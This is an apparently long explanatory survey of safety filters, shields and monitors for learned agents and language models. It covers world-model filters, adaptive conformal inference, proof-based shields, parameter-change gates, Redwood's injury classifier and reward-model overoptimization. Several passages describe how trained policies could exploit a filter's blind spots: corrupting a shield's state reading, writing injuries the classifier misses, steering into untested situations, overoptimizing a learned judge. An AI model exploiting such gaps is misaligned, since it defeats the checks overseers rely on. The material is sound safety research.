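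For each trained model, they chose the ten starting states with the least disagreement and the ten with the most. They used the model to predict 50 steps from each state, ten times. Then they ran the same actions in the real simulator and measured how far the predicted body positions were from the true ones.

From familiar starting states, the model's uncertainty stayed low while its prediction error grew. From unfamiliar ones, its uncertainty began high but soon fell to the same low level, and the error kept growing. When the model instead received a new camera image at every step, its predictions from familiar states remained accurate, and its large initial errors from unfamiliar states shrank.

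The likely reason is that the imagined rollouts drift back toward states that were common in training. The ensemble has plenty of data there, so its members agree even though the real robot is in a different state. Berger and colleagues compared this latent-space ensemble with one that predicts positions and velocities directly. From an unfamiliar state, the second ensemble's predictions became unstable, so the disagreement among its members rose along with the error. The finding may therefore not apply to methods such as Dyna-SAuR, which don't predict in a latent space.

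The evidence for the drift itself comes from two-dimensional plots of the latent states, which Berger and colleagues describe as observations, not definitive findings. They suspect that the way the world model learns its latent states causes the drift. If so, a better uncertainty estimate alone wouldn't fix it.

The imagined rollouts also predicted too much reward. A trained policy's familiar states are mostly ones in which it performs well, so a rollout that drifts toward them gets a high predicted reward. A policy trained in such a model could learn behavior that earns high reward only in imagination. Safety values might become too optimistic in the same way, as they did for the toy car that jumped out of the purple rectangle, but Berger and colleagues didn't test this.

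UNISafe has some protection against this drift, because one very uncertain step can make its safety value negative even if every later step looks familiar. This helps with the unfamiliar starts, which the researchers chose for their high disagreement, but not when the error grows from a familiar start without any rise in uncertainty.

### When internal warning signs do work

Other researchers have found that signals inside a world model can predict its errors well. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a large model on 200 simulated tasks and tested three signals. One measures how much the predicted next state varies when the model starts from different random noise. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a correlation of about 0.8 with the prediction error. Hansen and Wang argue that these errors come mainly from gaps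 in the training data, and they reduced the errors by collecting data where the signals were high.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) reports that ensemble disagreement ranked a Dreamer model's errors well near its training data but less reliably farther from it.

In *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and Nam describe a driving simulation in which the model's imagined states gradually lost information about an obstacle. A separate classifier scored 0.85 at detecting the obstacle from states that included the current image, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After 15 imagined steps, its score had fallen to 0.71. Ensemble disagreement scored 0.52 at detecting the obstacle, so it gave no useful warning. These results come from a single training run, and disagreement isn't quite meant for detecting obstacles.

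In the slippery zone, the same position and steering command now produce a different result, and a filter can learn this only from observed outcomes. This differs from the kind of data gap Hansen and Wang describe.

### Using the error the robot has just observed

Cao and Bansal's filter measures the world model's errors directly. At each step:

1. The world model predicts the next latent state.
2. The robot acts, and the encoder infers the actual latent state from the new camera image.
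3. The filter records the distance between the two states as the prediction error.
4. From the errors so far, it sets a radius that should contain most future errors.
5. For the policy's next proposed action, it predicts a latent state and searches within the radius for the state with the lowest safety value.
6. If that value is at or below a threshold, the fallback policy takes over.

When the car entered the slippery zone, the prediction error rose sharply and the radius grew. The search then found states with low safety values, and the fallback steered the car away in time.

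The radius comes from *adaptive conformal inference*, a method that Gibbs and Candès introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021). Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, it corrects itself after each observation:

α_(t+1) = α_t + λ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target share of errors outside the radius, α_t is the level in use at step t, and λ sets how fast the level adapts. The term err_t is 1 if the latest error was outside the radius and 0 otherwise. After t recorded errors, the new radius is the kth smallest error, where k is (t + 1)(1 − α_(t+1)) rounded up.

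Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. If the filter has recorded 99 errors and its current level is 0.2, the radius is the 80th smallest error.

- The next error is outside the radius. The level falls to 0.2 + 0.05 × (0.2 − 1) = 0.16, and the radius becomes the 85th smallest of 100 errors.
- The following error is inside it. The level rises to 0.16 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.17, and the radius becomes the 85th smallest of 101.

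An error outside the radius lowers the level by 0.04, and an error inside raises it by 0.01. The level therefore holds steady when one error in five is outside, which is the 20% target. Five errors outside the radius in a row would take the level from 0.2 to 0 and make the radius infinite. To prevent this, Cao and Bansal cap the radius at a value they calibrate on earlier runs. The filter also uses the cap at the start of a run, when it has few errors from which to calculate a radius.

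Gibbs and Candès prove that the long-run share of errors outside the radius approaches the target, whatever the data. When the level drops below 0, the radius is infinite, so the next error must be inside and the level rises again. The reverse happens above 1. The level thus always stays between −λ and 1 + λ, and adding up the updates over T steps gives

|share of errors outside − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + λ) / (λT).

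With Cao and Bansal's settings, the right-hand side is 17/T before the cap. After 17 steps the bound still permits any share, and after 1,000 steps the share is within 1.7 percentage points of 20%. A larger λ tightens the bound and speeds up the reaction but makes the radius less stable. Gibbs and Candès used a λ of 0.005, a tenth of Cao and Bansal's value, to predict stock market volatility.

### Checking the critic against itself

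An earlier method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), uses the same update rule with a different error. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, compare the critic's safety estimate before an action with a new estimate after it. The score is

max(Q − R, 0),

where Q is the estimate before the action and R is the estimate that the safety Bellman equation gives once the next state is known. If the critic keeps being too optimistic, ACoFi raises the safety value that an action needs in order to pass.

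The experiment compared ACoFi with a fixed threshold on a simulated car whose speed or steering varied randomly. The table gives averages over 16 runs of about 600 steps each. A step counts as unsafe if the learned safety value is too low.

| Condition | Unsafe steps, fixed | Unsafe steps, ACoFi | Fallback steps, fixed | Fallback steps, ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 22.3 |
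| Random speed | 3.8 | 2.0 | 13.9 | 22.2 |
| Random steering | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18.4 | 25.7 |
| Both random | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18.2 | 25.7 |

In a harder driving task, the car took 140 unsafe steps per 1,000 with the fixed threshold. With ACoFi, it took 54 at a target error rate of 50% and 20 at a target of 10%. Both filters greatly reduced the number of goals the car reached, from 5.9 per run without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and between 0.8 and 1.3 with ACoFi.

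These results count unsafe steps, not collisions, and unsafe steps are identified using the same learned values that control the filter. The results therefore leave out any danger the critic can't detect. ACoFi's guarantee has the same limit because it applies to the learned value, not the true risk.

In Cao and Bansal's test with the slippery car, ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the critic rated each new state at least as safe as it had predicted. The critic had learned from a world model in which the car always moved at the old speed. Its estimates were consistent with each other but wrong about how soon the car had to turn, and the car crashed.

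### A vase on the way to the shelf

Cao and Bansal then compared the filters on a simulated robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The task policy was a diffusion policy trained on 600 examples. The world model learned from 3,000 scripted runs, 1,286 of which failed.

Under normal conditions, their filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. They then changed the time step of the world model or delayed its camera images by up to four steps. With these changes, their filter had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the plain latent filter, although more of its runs went unfinished than under normal conditions.

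UNISafe had the fewest failures under these changed conditions, but the robot often stalled. The ensemble's members kept disagreeing, so the fallback kept taking over and often moved the arm into unfamiliar states it couldn't recover from. Cao and Bansal suggest that this task has so many possible images and contacts that disagreement is common even when nothing is wrong. They also point out that an unfinished run does less harm than a broken vase. By that standard UNISafe was the safest filter, but a robot that stalls so often isn't very useful.

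### 480 runs with a dustpan and a tomato

The researchers also tested the filters on a real arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a trash can. A throw failed if the tomato landed outside the can. They replayed 20 failed and 20 successful throws in each of three conditions with each of four filters, for 480 runs in total.

In familiar conditions, all four filters prevented many failed throws. When the recorded movement suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, ACoFi and the plain latent filter prevented few failures. UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many, because the movement was both unfamiliar and hard to predict.

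In the third condition, the camera images were delayed by ten steps, or two-thirds of a second. The new filter still rescued a significant number of throws, twice as many as the best of the other filters. In the example Cao and Bansal show, UNISafe's disagreement, which had been too high in the vase task, was too low to cross its threshold, probably because each old image looked normal.

These tests suit the new filter because delayed images and a changed time step create a mismatch between predictions and observations, which is what the filter measures. With only 20 failed throws per condition, even a filter that rescued all of them could have a true miss rate of 14%. A replayed movement also can't stall, so this test couldn't reveal the main weakness UNISafe showed in simulation.

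The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 or 18 for the others. That was fast enough for this robot, which has 67 milliseconds between actions.

### What the prediction error can't show

The filter reacts only after the world model has made a mistake. This worked in the slippery zone because the car still had room to turn when the model's predictions started to fail. If the zone had begun right in front of the obstacle, the first large error might have come too late. Observing even five errors in a row takes a third of a second on the real robot. The filter's caution at the start of a run doesn't help if the world changes later. The cap also limits how far the radius can grow.

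The guarantee for the capped filter is also weak. For the real robot, there is at least a 75% probability that the share of errors outside the radius is no more than 0.45 + 17/T in a run of T steps. For a ten-second run of 150 steps, that limit is 56%. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts making recovery movements that those runs didn't contain.

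More importantly, the guarantee covers prediction errors, not accidents. The errors outside the radius could all occur just before a crash. A rule that used an infinite radius on four steps out of five and a radius of zero on the fifth would also meet the 20% target, without using any information about the robot. Even when every error is inside the radius, the safety values may be wrong. In the slippery zone, they are still based on the car's old speed. Searching nearby states adds a margin but doesn't correct this, and the fallback policy was trained on the same world model.

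The filter also can't detect anything that the encoder leaves out. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) gives the example of two scenes that differ only in the position of a block. Pushing a ball in a certain direction is dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. If the encoder ignores the block, both scenes have the same latent state, and any filter that uses this state must treat them alike. The prediction error can be zero in both, because neither the prediction nor the observation includes the block.

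One remedy is to add a second encoder that learns only from safety labels. In a visual navigation test, Mootz and colleagues compared a filter that had this encoder with two other designs at the same target miss rate. It refused the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. But the encoder can't recover information that the camera doesn't capture.

Cao and Bansal tested their filter on fixed policies and recorded movements, so no policy was learning to get past it. A policy that gained reward from the filter's misses could learn to reach dangerous states that the world model predicts correctly but the safety values rate as safe. The Road Runner blocker, for example, was trained on some wrong labels. A world model could predict perfectly that the bird would wait in the corner for the coyote, so the radius would stay small, but a safety value trained on those labels might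 still rate the corner as safe.

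## Shields computed from a model of the environment

Most of the filters described so far learn from examples which states and actions are dangerous, so they can be wrong with high confidence. A shield instead computes the safe actions from a rule and a model of how the environment behaves. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) brought this approach to reinforcement learning. If the rule and the model are both correct, the shield lets no unsafe action through, no matter how much the policy is trained.

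### Solving a game in advance

The designer writes the rule in *temporal logic*, a formal language for what must always, never or eventually happen. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) gives the example of a car that must never collide and must stop at red lights. Software translates the rule into an automaton, a machine that tracks events and enters a failure state if they break the rule. The software then combines the automaton with an abstract model of the environment, which keeps only the details that matter for safety.

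The result is a game in which the agent picks an action and the environment picks any outcome the model allows. Solving the game means finding every state from which the agent can avoid failure forever.

Take a row of five cells. Cells 1 and 2 are floor, cells 3 and 4 are a conveyor belt, and cell 5 is a vat of acid. On the floor, a robot can stay where it is or move one cell left or right. On the belt, it moves one cell to the right whatever it does. The rule is never to enter the acid. Start with the four cells that aren't acid, and repeatedly remove any cell that the robot can't avoid leaving for a removed cell or the acid:

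- Round 1 removes cell 4, because the belt carries the robot into the acid.
- Round 2 removes cell 3, because it leads to cell 4.
- Round 3 removes nothing, because the robot can stay in cell 1 or cell 2.

The shield therefore blocks only one action, moving right from cell 2. The acid is three steps away at that point, so a filter that looked only two steps ahead would allow the move. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates the same problem with a robot that is doomed once it steps onto a conveyor belt.

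Now suppose the floor is slippery, so a move can take the robot either one cell or two. Moving right from cell 1 might land it on the belt, so the shield blocks that move too. It does so even if the robot slips only once in a thousand moves, because the game assumes the worst outcome.

Within its model, such a shield never lets the agent break the rule and intervenes only when necessary. These are the two properties of the perfect filter in Oh and colleagues' theorem.

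### What the guarantee assumes

The model must include every outcome that can really happen. Extra outcomes only cause false alarms, but a missing outcome can lead the shield to allow an unsafe action. For example, if the floor is slippery and the model leaves this out, the shield allows the robot to move right from cell 1, and the robot may slide onto the belt.

The shield must also receive the correct state. If a camera reports cell 1 when the robot is in cell 2, the shield allows the step onto the belt, even though its solution to the game is correct. In many systems, a learned network would have to read the state from images, and that network can fail in unfamiliar situations. The rule must also cover everything the designer wants to prevent, and the agent must start in a state from which it can stay safe.

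Training can also lead a policy to exploit these gaps. If the robot earned a reward for grabbing packages from the belt, training could reinforce behavior that made the camera report the wrong cell.

Few environments are simple enough to solve in advance. Giacobbe and Kroening's shield for Atari games instead uses the game's emulator as the model and tries action sequences up to five steps ahead. A game with 18 actions has about 1.9 million five-step sequences, which makes the method too slow to use during training.

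### Sampling futures from a learned model

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the hand-built model with a learned one. People only have to supply a way to label which states break the rule. The system learns a world model, a task policy that maximizes reward, a backup policy that minimizes violations, and two safety critics. At each step in their Atari experiments:

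1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The world model generates 512 possible futures, each of which starts with that action and follows the task policy for 15 steps.
3. The critics estimate the risk beyond those 15 steps, which extends the look-ahead to 30 steps, or about two seconds of play.
4. If at least 99% of the futures look safe, the action goes through. Otherwise the backup policy chooses.

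The shield is meant to allow a violation risk of up to 10% over the look-ahead period. It reserves 9 percentage points of this for error in the estimate, so it intervenes if more than 5 of the 512 futures contain a violation.

The system uses the lower of the two critics' risk estimates to avoid being too cautious, whereas Recovery RL uses the higher one. In the earlier example, a single critic underestimates the risk enough to pass an unsafe action 16% of the time. With two independent critics, using the lower estimate would pass it 29% of the time, and using the higher would pass it about 3% of the time.

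### How many samples are enough?

Let p be the chance, according to the model, that the agent stays safe over the next n steps, and let p̂ be the share of safe futures among m independent samples. Each sample counts as 1 or 0, so Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

To keep this probability below δ, we need

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05. The natural logarithm of 40 is about 3.69, and dividing it by 0.02 gives 184.4, so 185 samples are enough. An error of 0.01 would require 18,445 samples.

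This covers only sampling error. If q is the real chance of staying safe, then

|p̂ − q| ≤ |p̂ − p| + |p − q|,

and more samples reduce only the first term on the right. If a world model predicts that a car will jump out of an obstacle to safety, as in the toy car example, every sampled future can look safe no matter how many the shield draws.

Goodall and Belardinelli give a separate condition for the model's accuracy. Let α be the largest difference between the real and predicted probabilities of any event one step ahead, in any state. Over n steps, these differences can add up to nα. If we allow half of the error ε for the model and half for sampling, α must be at most ε/(2n), and the number of samples rises to (2/ε²) ln(2/δ). An error of 0.1 over 30 steps then requires 738 samples and one-step predictions that are never off by more than 0.17 percentage points.

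The 2023 paper allows twice this model error, which seems too loose. If the model leaves out a small real risk α at every step, the risk over n steps is close to nα, but the paper's proof counts only half of that. The condition in the 2024 paper implies the stricter limit.

Such accuracy takes a lot of data. In a grid world with four actions and four possible next cells, Goodall and Belardinelli's formula requires about 37 million tries of each action in a cell. Fewer may be enough in practice, but the tries have to include any dangerous actions that the policy is likely to take.

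### Results in games and simulated vehicles

The Atari experiments compared shielded DreamerV3 with DreamerV3 alone and with DreamerV3 plus a penalty for violations that adapts during training. Each agent trained once per game, for 10 million steps.

| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, penalty | Violations, shield | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
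| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, by between 21% and 97%, but more than 10,000 violations remained even in the best case. In Enduro, two other learning algorithms with no shield crashed less often than the shielded agent. The world model, the critics and the backup policy all start untrained, so the shield offers little protection early in training.

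The best scores were about the same or higher with the shield. Goodall and Belardinelli think this is because avoiding violations also helps an agent win these games. Unlike in Road Runner, the policy therefore had little incentive to look for violations that the world model failed to predict.

Safety and reward conflict more in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that the 2024 paper used. A vehicle must reach goals without entering hazard zones, but the shortest route may cross one. The task policy kept proposing that route and the shield kept braking, so the vehicle made little progress. The researchers therefore also penalized the task policy for predicted violations and tested three versions of the penalty.

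Across three tasks, these agents had 41% to 63% fewer violations than an agent with an adaptive penalty and no shield. They also earned less reward, with an average return of 9.2 to 10.6 on the hardest task, compared with 15.8 for the unshielded agent. The shielded agents used different penalties from the unshielded one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shield. In a run ten times as long, performance with the simplest penalty became unstable.

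### Checking whether the backup can still recover

The 2023 shield estimates what will happen if the task policy continues, which doesn't show whether the backup policy could still prevent a violation. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead estimates the risk of a violation if the agent takes the proposed action once and follows the backup policy from then on. Its shield allows the action if this risk is below a small limit ε_t, and the limits for all steps add up to at most ε.

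During a run, the risk under the backup policy stays the same on average when the backup acts, and rises by at most ε_t on average when the task policy acts. The total chance of a violation is therefore at most the backup's risk at the start plus the sum of the ε_t. The paper puts this total at ε, which is right if the starting risk is negligible. But the paper allows a starting risk of almost ε, in which case the total could be nearly 2ε.

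This argument works for any task policy, including one that is searching for gaps, as long as the risk estimates are correct. RECREG has three ways to get them:

- In exact mode, the designer knows all the transition probabilities, and the guarantee holds from the first step.
- In model-based mode, the system estimates the probabilities by counting. The visits it needs for each state and action grow with the number of states and with (H/ε)², where H is how far ahead it must look. With H = 30 and ε = 0.01, the second factor alone is 9 million.
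- In model-free mode, the system learns the risk directly, and the guarantee holds only once learning has converged.

The two learning modes need data on dangerous actions, which a working shield prevents the agent from collecting.

RECREG also changes how the task policy learns from being overridden. A rejected action gets a value of zero, so in tasks without negative rewards, training does not reinforce proposing it. Recovery RL instead credits the proposed action with the reward that the recovery action earns.

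In small environments, RECREG reached its target safety level in nearly every case, with exceptions mainly in the larger ones. The paper compares exact mode with ProbShield, an earlier method that also requires known probabilities:

| Environment | Target safety | RECREG safety | ProbShield safety | RECREG return | ProbShield return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 96% | 95.1% | 99.0% | −21.4 | −26.0 |
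| Bridge crossing | 95% | 100% | 97.8% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colour bomb | 99% | 99.7% | 98.5% | 26.3 | 19.0 |
| Mini Pacman | 99% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 0.995 | 0.966 |

Each method fell slightly short of the target once, by no more than the uncertainty in the measurement.

Goodall and Belardinelli also tested a version of RECREG with a world model on Seaquest. One rule required the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and counting those steps takes an automaton with 31 states. RECREG earned more reward than both the 2023 shield and an adaptive penalty, and had a low violation rate. Its guarantee again depends on the accuracy of the world model.

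### A proposed limit on classifiers

The original shield's guarantee comes from a proof that covers every case in its model, while a learned filter classifies one case at a time. Scrivens (2026) argues in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* that only the proof-based approach can keep a self-improving system safe. Such a system repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters, and a gate approves or rejects each one.

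Let δ_n be the chance that the gate approves an unsafe change at step n, and a_n the chance that it approves a safe one. Scrivens imposes two conditions:

- The sum of all the δ_n is finite, so total risk stays bounded.
- The sum of all the a_n is infinite, so the system never stops improving.

The argument assumes that safe and unsafe changes overlap, meaning that any set of changes with some chance of containing a safe one also has some chance of containing an unsafe one. To approve fewer unsafe changes, the gate must then approve fewer safe ones too. Hölder's inequality makes this precise:

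a_n ≤ C · δ_n^β,

where β is between 0 and 1, and C depends on how easy it is to tell the two groups apart. Suppose the gate becomes stricter over time so that δ_n = 0.1/n², and β is 2/3. Then a_n is at most a constant divided by n^(4/3), and these terms have a finite sum. The gate eventually approves almost nothing.

Scrivens also calculates a limit for finite runs, assuming that the features of safe and unsafe changes follow two bell curves one standard deviation apart. If the gate's chances of approving an unsafe change at each step (δ_n) may add up to 1, its chances of approving a safe change (a_n) can add up to at most 9 over 100 steps, 18 over 1,000 and 87 over a million. For a gate that approved half of the safe changes and no unsafe ones, the a_n would add up to 500,000 over a million steps.

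However, the impossibility proof only covers gates whose δ_n shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1. The sum of δ_n is also finite if δ_n = 1/(n ln² n), which shrinks more slowly, and Scrivens acknowledges that the best classifier may then meet both conditions. It does in the bell-curve example, because a_n is then at least roughly e^(√(2 ln n))/(n ln² n), and these terms have an infinite sum. A classifier could therefore keep approving safe changes forever with bounded risk, though it would do so very slowly.

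### Eighteen classifiers and a distance check

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) tested 18 classifiers on a small neural network that steers a simulated robot around three obstacles. The network had 240 parameters, and each proposed change added random noise to all of them. About 19% of the changes to a safe controller left it safe.

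None of the classifiers met both conditions. A gate that was trained only once approved 37% of unsafe changes and 42% of safe ones. Another, which was retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. A deep network that classified all its training examples correctly was also unreliable on new changes.

These results show that the classifiers were poor, but they are weak evidence for the theorem. Fifteen of the 18 used fixed thresholds, so their error rates didn't shrink over time. The total risk from any constant error rate above zero grows without limit, so even a classifier that approved one unsafe change in a billion would have failed.

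The alternative is to check how far a controller's parameters are from those of a controller that has passed a full safety test. Suppose the tested controller came no closer than m to any obstacle, and changing the parameters by a distance x never moves the robot's path by more than L·x, where L is a *Lipschitz constant*. Then any controller whose parameters are within r = m/L of the tested controller's also avoids the obstacles. With m = 0.326 and L = 44.57, the radius r was 0.0073.

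In the main test, the distance check approved all 500 proposed changes, taking 0.01 milliseconds per change, compared with 410 for the full safety test. All 500 were safe, so a gate that approved everything would have scored just as well. The changes were also about 30 times smaller than the ones the classifiers had to assess. At that larger size, a typical change is 21 times the radius, and the distance check approves fewer than one in a million.

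The distance check is a yes-or-no gate, but the limit on classifiers doesn't apply to it because the region around the verified controller contains safe changes and no unsafe ones, which breaks the overlap assumption. A classifier that received the distance as its input and used the same threshold would make the same decisions. The two methods therefore differ in the proof that a region is safe, which a classifier could also use.

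### What the distance check leaves open

The second condition counts only approvals, so a gate could meet it by approving infinitely many changes within one small region, even if the controller never moved further than r from where it started. To go further, the system must run the full safety test on a new controller and draw a new region around it. Scrivens did this ten times in a row and improved the obstacle task's score by 10.4% on average. In the run shown in the paper, the safety margin shrank from 0.357 to 0.050, because better controllers passed closer to the obstacles.

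The proof also covers only the situations in the full safety test, which in the main experiment were 100 pairs of start and target positions. The robot could still hit an obstacle with a different pair, so the check doesn't protect against drift into new situations. Within the tested situations, it has an advantage over a classifier because, if L is correct, every controller in the region is safe, including any that an optimizer picks.

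For small controllers, Scrivens calculated L analytically, but the resulting regions were tiny. With 17,408 parameters, the radius was 0.00003, compared with 0.024 when L was estimated from random changes. Many of the other experiments used estimates of L. In one of five runs with a simulated robot arm and obstacles, the gate approved 6 unsafe controllers in 400 checks. Either L was too low or the arm met situations outside the safety test.

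Estimates are even less reliable for language models. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model, Scrivens estimated L from 100 random directions and multiplied it by five as a safety margin. A change counted as unsafe if it doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. But the model had 147,456 adjustable parameters, and in a space that large a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the most dangerous one. If perplexity changed linearly, the steepest of 100 random directions would typically have about 1/140 of the maximum slope. Even after multiplying by five, L would be about 28 times too small. Testing random changes would rarely reveal the error, but an optimizer could move straight in the dangerous direction.

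Scrivens sampled 50 changes inside the region and all were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 sampled outside it. The region's radius was capped at 2.53, half the size of the model's adjustable parameters. Without the cap, m/L would have given a radius of about 97.

The largest experiment, in Scrivens's second paper, fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps. The distance check approved 158 of them, and the model passed a ten-prompt safety test on each of the other 42. With a stricter 50-prompt test, the distance check approved 151 steps, and the model failed the test on 20 of the other 49. The finished model also failed. This could not have happened if the gate had worked as described, because every approved model would have passed the test or been close enough to one that had.

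## Text classifiers and monitors of language models

Scrivens's gates check changes to a model's parameters. A filter that checks each text a language model proposes is closer to the problem Christiano described in 2016. At his suggestion, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to build a filter that would almost never miss a text it should block. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the result.

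### A filter for injuries in stories

In the task, a language model reads three sentences of fan fiction and writes the next one. The new sentence counts as a catastrophe if it introduces a physical injury to any character. A classifier scores each proposed sentence, and the system discards any that scores above a threshold and asks the model for another.

The researchers trained the classifier on about 166,000 story snippets that contractors had labeled. They then ran three rounds of adversarial training, each time searching for failures and retraining on them. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious snippets that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, another language model paraphrased these snippets. In the third, contractors used a tool that suggested edits.

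The team chose the strictest threshold that barely affected the quality of the stories. The filter blocks any sentence that the classifier gives more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Misses among 2,447 injurious snippets | 2 | 2 |
| False alarms on harmless snippets | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| How often raters preferred the filtered text (50% = no difference) | 49.3% | 49.4% |
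| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

An intermediate version of the classifier had three misses. The false alarms caused almost no problems in this task, because a story can continue in many harmless ways. Ziegler and colleagues say this may not hold for other writing tasks.

The test on ordinary snippets can't show whether adversarial training helped. With two misses in 2,447, the true miss rate could be about 1 in 390, and even a classifier with no misses wouldn't have been clearly better than one with two. The longer search times are better evidence of an improvement, at least against the kinds of attack used in training. But the tool accepted an attack once the score fell below 5%. The finished filter's limit is much stricter, at 0.2%, so the times don't measure how long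 it would take to get past it.

### The researchers' second thoughts

A few months later, Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) called the tone of the project's first announcement too positive. The team had aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen well short. Adversarial training hadn't reduced the failure rate on random samples. After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes using the tool to write a sentence with an obvious and gruesome death that the classifier would miss. The classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% chance of being injurious.

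The team had several explanations. The contractors were told to get the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier had few blatant ones to learn from. Many contractors also kept reusing a simple trick they had found, because the researchers updated the classifier only once during the final round. The classifier was also too small to learn much from the examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it still rated more than 99% of the held-out examples from the third round as safe.

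Redwood Research also suspected that the classifier had learned to recognize the style of the attacks. If so, it became more likely to flag text that looked like a contractor's edit without getting better at detecting injuries, and the doubled search times overstate its robustness. The team didn't regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails, since better choices might have led to a better filter.

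### Why rejecting text is a mild form of optimization

In this experiment, people searched for the classifier's errors, but the story generator didn't. In Filan's podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability*, Ziegler explains that the team didn't train the generator against the classifier. The generator stayed the same, and the filter discarded some of its sentences.

This limits how much harm the filter's errors can do. Let P(x) be the chance that the generator proposes text x, and suppose the filter accepts a share A of all proposals. The chance Q(x) that the system outputs x is then

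Q(x) = P(x)/A if the filter accepts x, and 0 if it rejects x.

The ratio Q/P that governed the miss rate in the first section is therefore at most 1/A. Ziegler and colleagues' filter rejected 50–60% of proposals. If it rejects 55%, A is 0.45 and the ratio is at most about 2.2. So if the filter misses an injury in 2 of every 100,000 proposals, about 4.4 of every 100,000 outputs contain one.

The factor of 2.2 compares outputs with all proposals pooled together, and the factor for a single prompt can be higher. If the filter rejects 98% of proposals for a prompt with a violent scene, its factor is 50. Limiting the number of attempts also caps the factor. In one quality test, Ziegler and colleagues stopped after 100 proposals. No text could then become more than 100 times as likely as in a single attempt, because it had only 100 chances to appear.

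Training the generator against the classifier would remove both caps, leaving only the limit that a probability can't exceed 1. Suppose readers like violent stories, and the generator earns a reward for each violent sentence that gets through. Training could then make it write only injury sentences that the filter misses. Their share would rise from 2 in 100,000 to 100%, a factor of 50,000.

Longer stories could also take the generator into text unlike the test snippets. Filan suggested testing this by letting it write one sentence after another and checking for injuries as it went. Ziegler expected the stories to become rather dull, since each accepted sentence makes the scene more peaceful. That drift would be harmless, but the paper's tests covered only one sentence at a time. Filan also asked about a system that deliberately steers into situations nobody has tested and fails only there.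 Ziegler answered that such steering is already unacceptable and that human oversight should detect it before the failure, though he knew of no good way to measure it with a generator that wasn't trying to steer.

### How far a learned judge can be pushed

Developers train language models against learned reward models, usually to make the language models' answers more helpful. These reward models are like the one in ReQueST, except that they learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy is trained to score higher on such a reward model.

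Human labels were too expensive for this, so a large reward model played the part of the humans. It compared pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from about 90,000 of its verdicts. The researchers then optimized a language model against a small judge and used the large one to measure the true quality. They tried two methods:

- In *best-of-n* sampling, the model writes n answers and the small judge picks its favorite.
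- In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself to raise the small judge's score.

They measured how far the policy had moved by the *KL divergence*, the average of ln(Q(x)/P(x)) over the new policy's answers, measured in nats. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers. The injury filter's rejections move the policy by only ln(1/0.45), or 0.8 nats. A policy that gave only the missed 2 in 100,000 answers would have a divergence of at least ln 50,000, or 10.8 nats.

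With both methods, true quality first rose and then fell, while the small judge's score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers found that the gain in true quality follows

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d).

α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the judge's errors reduce them. Both can depend on the judge's size and the amount of training data. With best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. With reinforcement learning, the corresponding ratio is e², or about 7.4. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

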